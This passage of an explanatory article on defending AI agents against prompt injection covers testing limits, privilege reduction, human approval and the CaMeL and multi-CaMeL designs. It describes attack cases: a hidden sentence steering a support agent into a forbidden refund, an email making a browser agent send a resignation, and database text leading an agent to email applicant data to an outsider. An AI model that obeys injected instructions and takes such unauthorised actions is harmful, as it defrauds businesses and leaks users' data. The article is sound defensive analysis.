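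The testers found that uncertainty about the overall success rate stopped shrinking after about five attempts per puzzle. Five attempts may be enough to estimate an average, but a failure that occurs on 5 percent of runs would appear in a set of five only 23 percent of the time. The part of the exercise on fraud and data leaks did include injections, and its main results came from a single run for each combination of model and language.

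The calculations also assume the system stays the same. If the shop changes the model version, edits the system prompt or adds a tool, the old runs were done on a system it no longer uses. Repeating 2,995 runs after every update could cost more than the refunds they prevent.

An attacker breaks the remaining assumption, that the attack stays the same. He looks for wording that the tests missed instead of picking tickets at random from the shop's test set, and a low failure rate on old wording doesn't limit the failure rate on new wording. *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, from the security firm NVISO, describes a team that tested a chatbot against known tricks for extracting its system prompt. Two days after launch, a user extracted it with a variation that the tests didn't include. Claude Code's Auto Mode had 720 clean runs before Rehberger found an attack that usually worked.

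### Why determinism isn't protection

Removing randomness from an agent makes it easier to test, but not necessarily safer. A developer who has the exact input that caused a failure then needs only one run to check whether a repair works on that input. NVISO recommends a fixed seed or a temperature of zero for regression tests, which check that an old fault hasn't come back, but notes that the model can still be manipulated.

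In the earlier three-token example, "refuse" had a score of 2. Suppose one version of the hidden sentence raises the score of "refund" to 2.1 and another raises it to 1.9. At temperature 1, the first version succeeds on 45 percent of runs and the second on 40 percent. At temperature zero, on a server that always calculates the same scores, the first version always succeeds and the second never does.

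A slight rewording can therefore turn an attack that always fails into one that always works. An attacker who finds such wording can rely on it as long as the context stays the same. But customers have different names and orders, so the same hidden sentence would still succeed on some tickets and fail on others. To the shop, the system's failures would look as random as before.

The joint exercise offers some evidence that a low temperature doesn't make agents safer. South Korean testers ran one model at 11 temperatures from 0 to 1, five times each, and found no significant difference in how safely it behaved. But they could have missed a small effect, since they relied on two judging models that disagreed with human reviewers on 15 to 41 percent of tasks in the main exercise, depending on the judge and the language.

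### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

Even if testing can't rule out a successful injection, the shop can limit in advance the harm one could do. David C, who considers safeguards outside the model most important, recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. This rule came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista.

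A customer may ask for a refund but can't grant himself one. Under this rule, an agent that has read his ticket could only submit a refund request with an order number. An ordinary program would check that the order belongs to that customer and is within the 30-day limit, so it would reject the kettle refund on every run. Programmers would still have to test this program, but they can test a date comparison in the usual way.

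OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses a similar example, comparing an agent to a support worker who can issue refunds and gift cards. Customers will sometimes deceive him, so the company's other systems flag possible phishing emails and limit how much he can refund.

These limits don't stop abuse that falls within them. A customer could still invent a leak and get a refund on a kettle he bought 10 days ago, and a hidden sentence could help him. A cap on refunds per customer would limit that loss but not prevent it.

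Developers can also separate the reading of untrusted text from sensitive actions. OpenAI looks for combinations of a source, through which an attacker can influence the agent, and a sink, an ability that becomes dangerous when misused. In EchoLeak, the source was the attacker's email and the sink was loading an image from a web address. A check called Safe Url is supposed to detect when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. The software then either blocks the transmission or shows the user the information and asks for approval.

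Some developers go further and give up on general-purpose agents for risky work. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by 11 researchers from organizations including IBM, Google and Microsoft. Their designs trade an agent's ability to solve arbitrary tasks for better security.

### Asking a person to approve

An agent can also ask someone to approve each sensitive action. This works best when the action is rare and an error would be obvious. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one of the company's tests, in which a user asked a browser agent to write an out-of-office reply. A malicious email in the inbox made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. Most people would notice the error if the agent asked them to approve the resignation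 before sending it.

A forbidden refund is harder to spot among a hundred legitimate ones. People who have to approve things all day tend to stop reading them. Willison (2025) points out in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that this can happen to anyone, citing the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email when he was jet-lagged.

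The contents of the approval request also matter. If the shop's employee sees only the agent's note that the customer qualifies, he is checking the agent's work against the agent's own account of it. He needs to see the purchase date, taken directly from the database.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, the 2025 design from Google and ETH Zurich, separates planning from reading within a single task. It builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which uses one model to plan and act and another to read untrusted text. Willison illustrates CaMeL with the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting.

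1. A privileged model receives the user's request but no outside text. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python that fetches the last email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the privileged model.
3. To get the address, the interpreter passes the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools. This model must return its answer in a fixed form, in this case an email address.
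4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with the people who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities. A value calculated from another inherits its tags, so the system treats Bob's address as untrusted because it came from the email.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the call and its tags. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that each policy is a Python function that allows or denies the call. A policy could let the reminder go only to addresses the user already trusts, and have the assistant ask him about any other.

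An injection in the email can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, but it can't make the assistant delete files, because the privileged model finished the program before anything read the email. Willison's original pattern had no tags or policies, so an attacker could still have redirected a document meant for Bob. With CaMeL, a suitable policy would block the redirection.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call the main guarantee control-flow integrity. The user's request and other trusted information determine in advance every sequence of tool calls the agent can make. This holds for every output of the quarantined model, however unlikely. Whether an injection fools that model on one run in a thousand or on every run, it can't add a tool call that the program doesn't contain.

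*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a related property for a mathematical model of such systems. Changing data that is labeled untrusted can't affect any value that tests as trusted.

CaMeL's main guarantee wouldn't by itself have stopped the kettle refund. The employee asked the agent to deal with a ticket, so the program might include an instruction to issue a refund if the customer qualifies. If the quarantined model uses the ticket to decide whether the customer qualifies, the hidden sentence can lead it to answer yes. The agent then follows a path already in the program. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a breach of control-flow integrity. To prevent the refund, the shop would need to write its date check as a policy.

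An injection can also falsify information without causing a tool call. If a user asks for a summary of a web page, an injection in the page can still influence what the quarantined model writes.

### Gaps between agents and in the software

Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom helped design CaMeL, found that its guarantee can fail when several agents work together. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, in which a coordinating agent could ask one agent to query a database and another to send messages. The user wanted a summary of job applicants sent to Julie on Slack, but the database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider.

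The first two agents correctly treated the database's contents as untrusted. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction from its user, so its privileged model read the injection and added a step that emailed the data to the outsider. The researchers call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any such hierarchy of two or more agents has this weakness if even one tool returns untrusted data.

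Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent separate inputs for instructions and data. The interpreter blocks any request whose instructions depend on a tool's output. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in 949 tests of each arrangement.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
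| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 percent. GPT-5.5 also scored zero without any protection, so this test isn't evidence that multi-CaMeL made it safer. GPT-5.5 may just be good at resisting the attacks in this benchmark, and the researchers warn against reading its zero as general robustness. The reason to expect more from multi-CaMeL is the argument about how it works.

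That argument depends on the interpreter working correctly. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, *The LLMbda Calculus* identified two faults in CaMeL's software. The first is that the interpreter can fail to track influence that passes through a condition. Suppose a program sets a flag to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email mentions an invoice. If the email doesn't mention one, the flag may keep its trusted tag even though its value depended on the email. The second fault is that CaMeL retries failed programs, and the pattern of failures can leak information. Multi-CaMeL doesn't retry, but it inherits the first fault. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) adds that CaMeL's designers acknowledge some remaining side channels, which are indirect ways for information to leak.

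Someone also has to write the policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without any, because the results would have depended on which ones they chose. Willison notes that CaMeL's designers list the need to specify and maintain policies among its limitations. He has two decades of experience in application security and worries about leaving this to ordinary users.

CaMeL also applies its policies to each tool call as it happens, so some rules are hard to express. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires its agent to resolve or escalate every incident before it finishes. No single tool call breaks this rule. Their extension, CaMeLoT, turns the whole program into a diagram of possible steps and checks every path before anything runs. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT returns it to the privileged model, which tries to repair the program. CaMeLoT simplifies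 loops to keep the number of steps finite, so it may reject some safe programs.

### What CaMeL costs

An agent that must plan before it reads anything completes fewer tasks. On 112 multi-step tasks from a benchmark about industrial equipment, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by another 3.2 points across all five models and another 0.85 points for the strongest two. The drop may keep shrinking as models get better at planning, though five models are limited evidence of a trend.

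Most of these failures occurred because the agent had committed to a program too early. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected can call another tool, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already provides for it. Sometimes an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the program continued without detecting the substitution. Developers also have to describe exactly what each tool returns, because the privileged model writes the code without access to the results.

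A support agent seems a hard case for this design. The instruction "Deal with this ticket" gives the privileged model almost no information about the work, and the model can't read the ticket for the details. The shop could have it plan for refunds, exchanges and late deliveries, and pass everything else to an employee. That would probably cover much of the work, but the system would be closer to a fixed form, with a model that is good at reading tickets to fill it in, than to the agent the shop bought.

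### What developers expect to achieve

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that the nature of the problem makes deterministic guarantees "challenging". To make attacks steadily harder and more expensive, it trained a model to attack its browser agent. The attacking model tries an injection in a simulator, reads the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the injection. OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks that worked. By March 2026, OpenAI was also arguing that developers should limit the damage from attacks that get through.

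The CaMeL researchers at Google and ETH Zurich wrote in their paper that prompt injections are not yet solved, Willison reports. They claim strong guarantees against unintended actions and data leaks, while OpenAI claims no such guarantees for its training. Anthropic's published attack success rates for Opus 5 are low but not zero. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a researcher from OWASP still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June 2026.

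### Lower success rates or enforced limits?

Willison argues that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will look for the 1 percent of attacks that work. Web developers wouldn't accept a defence against SQL injection that failed once in a hundred attempts.

The case for relying on lower failure rates is that shops already accept some losses from customers who deceive their staff. If an agent is deceived less often than a person and each mistake costs the price of a kettle, strict limits that stop it from finishing 13 to 22 more tasks in every hundred could cost more than they save.

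Lowering an attack's success rate also helps more when someone is monitoring the system. David C points out that an attacker will probably need to refine his attack, so failed tool calls can expose him. Suppose the shop notices every failed injection and blocks a customer after ten. An attack with a 5 percent success rate would have a 40 percent chance of getting through within ten attempts, while one with a 0.2 percent success rate would have a 2 percent chance.

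But the comparison with employees is imperfect, because a con artist who deceives one employee has to start again with the next, while an injection that works on a model may work at every company that uses it. An attacker can also practise on his own account, where the shop never sees his failures, or send the same email to many people. If his success rate falls by a factor of ten, he may just make ten times as many attempts.

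Whether a low rate of successful attacks is acceptable seems to depend mostly on the worst harm a single success could cause. If an attacker can only obtain a gift card, a low rate is probably enough, and a daily cap would limit the losses from anyone who found a reliable method. If the action can't be undone, such as publishing private records, a developer would need to know that the rate was extremely low even against attacks nobody has written yet, and can't learn that from any number of clean runs. An enforced limit works without that knowledge, provided someone chooses the right limit and writes the code correctly.

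The two approaches also complement each other, because enforced limits leave some harmful actions possible and the model's own resistance determines how often they happen. David C fears that developers will adopt neither in time. SQL injection was known in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, and better defaults made them rare only after a decade of breaches. His test is whether a system can tolerate the remaining risk. By that test, a language model may well be a poor choice for an agent that has to read strangers' emails, open confidential files and send messages without approval.
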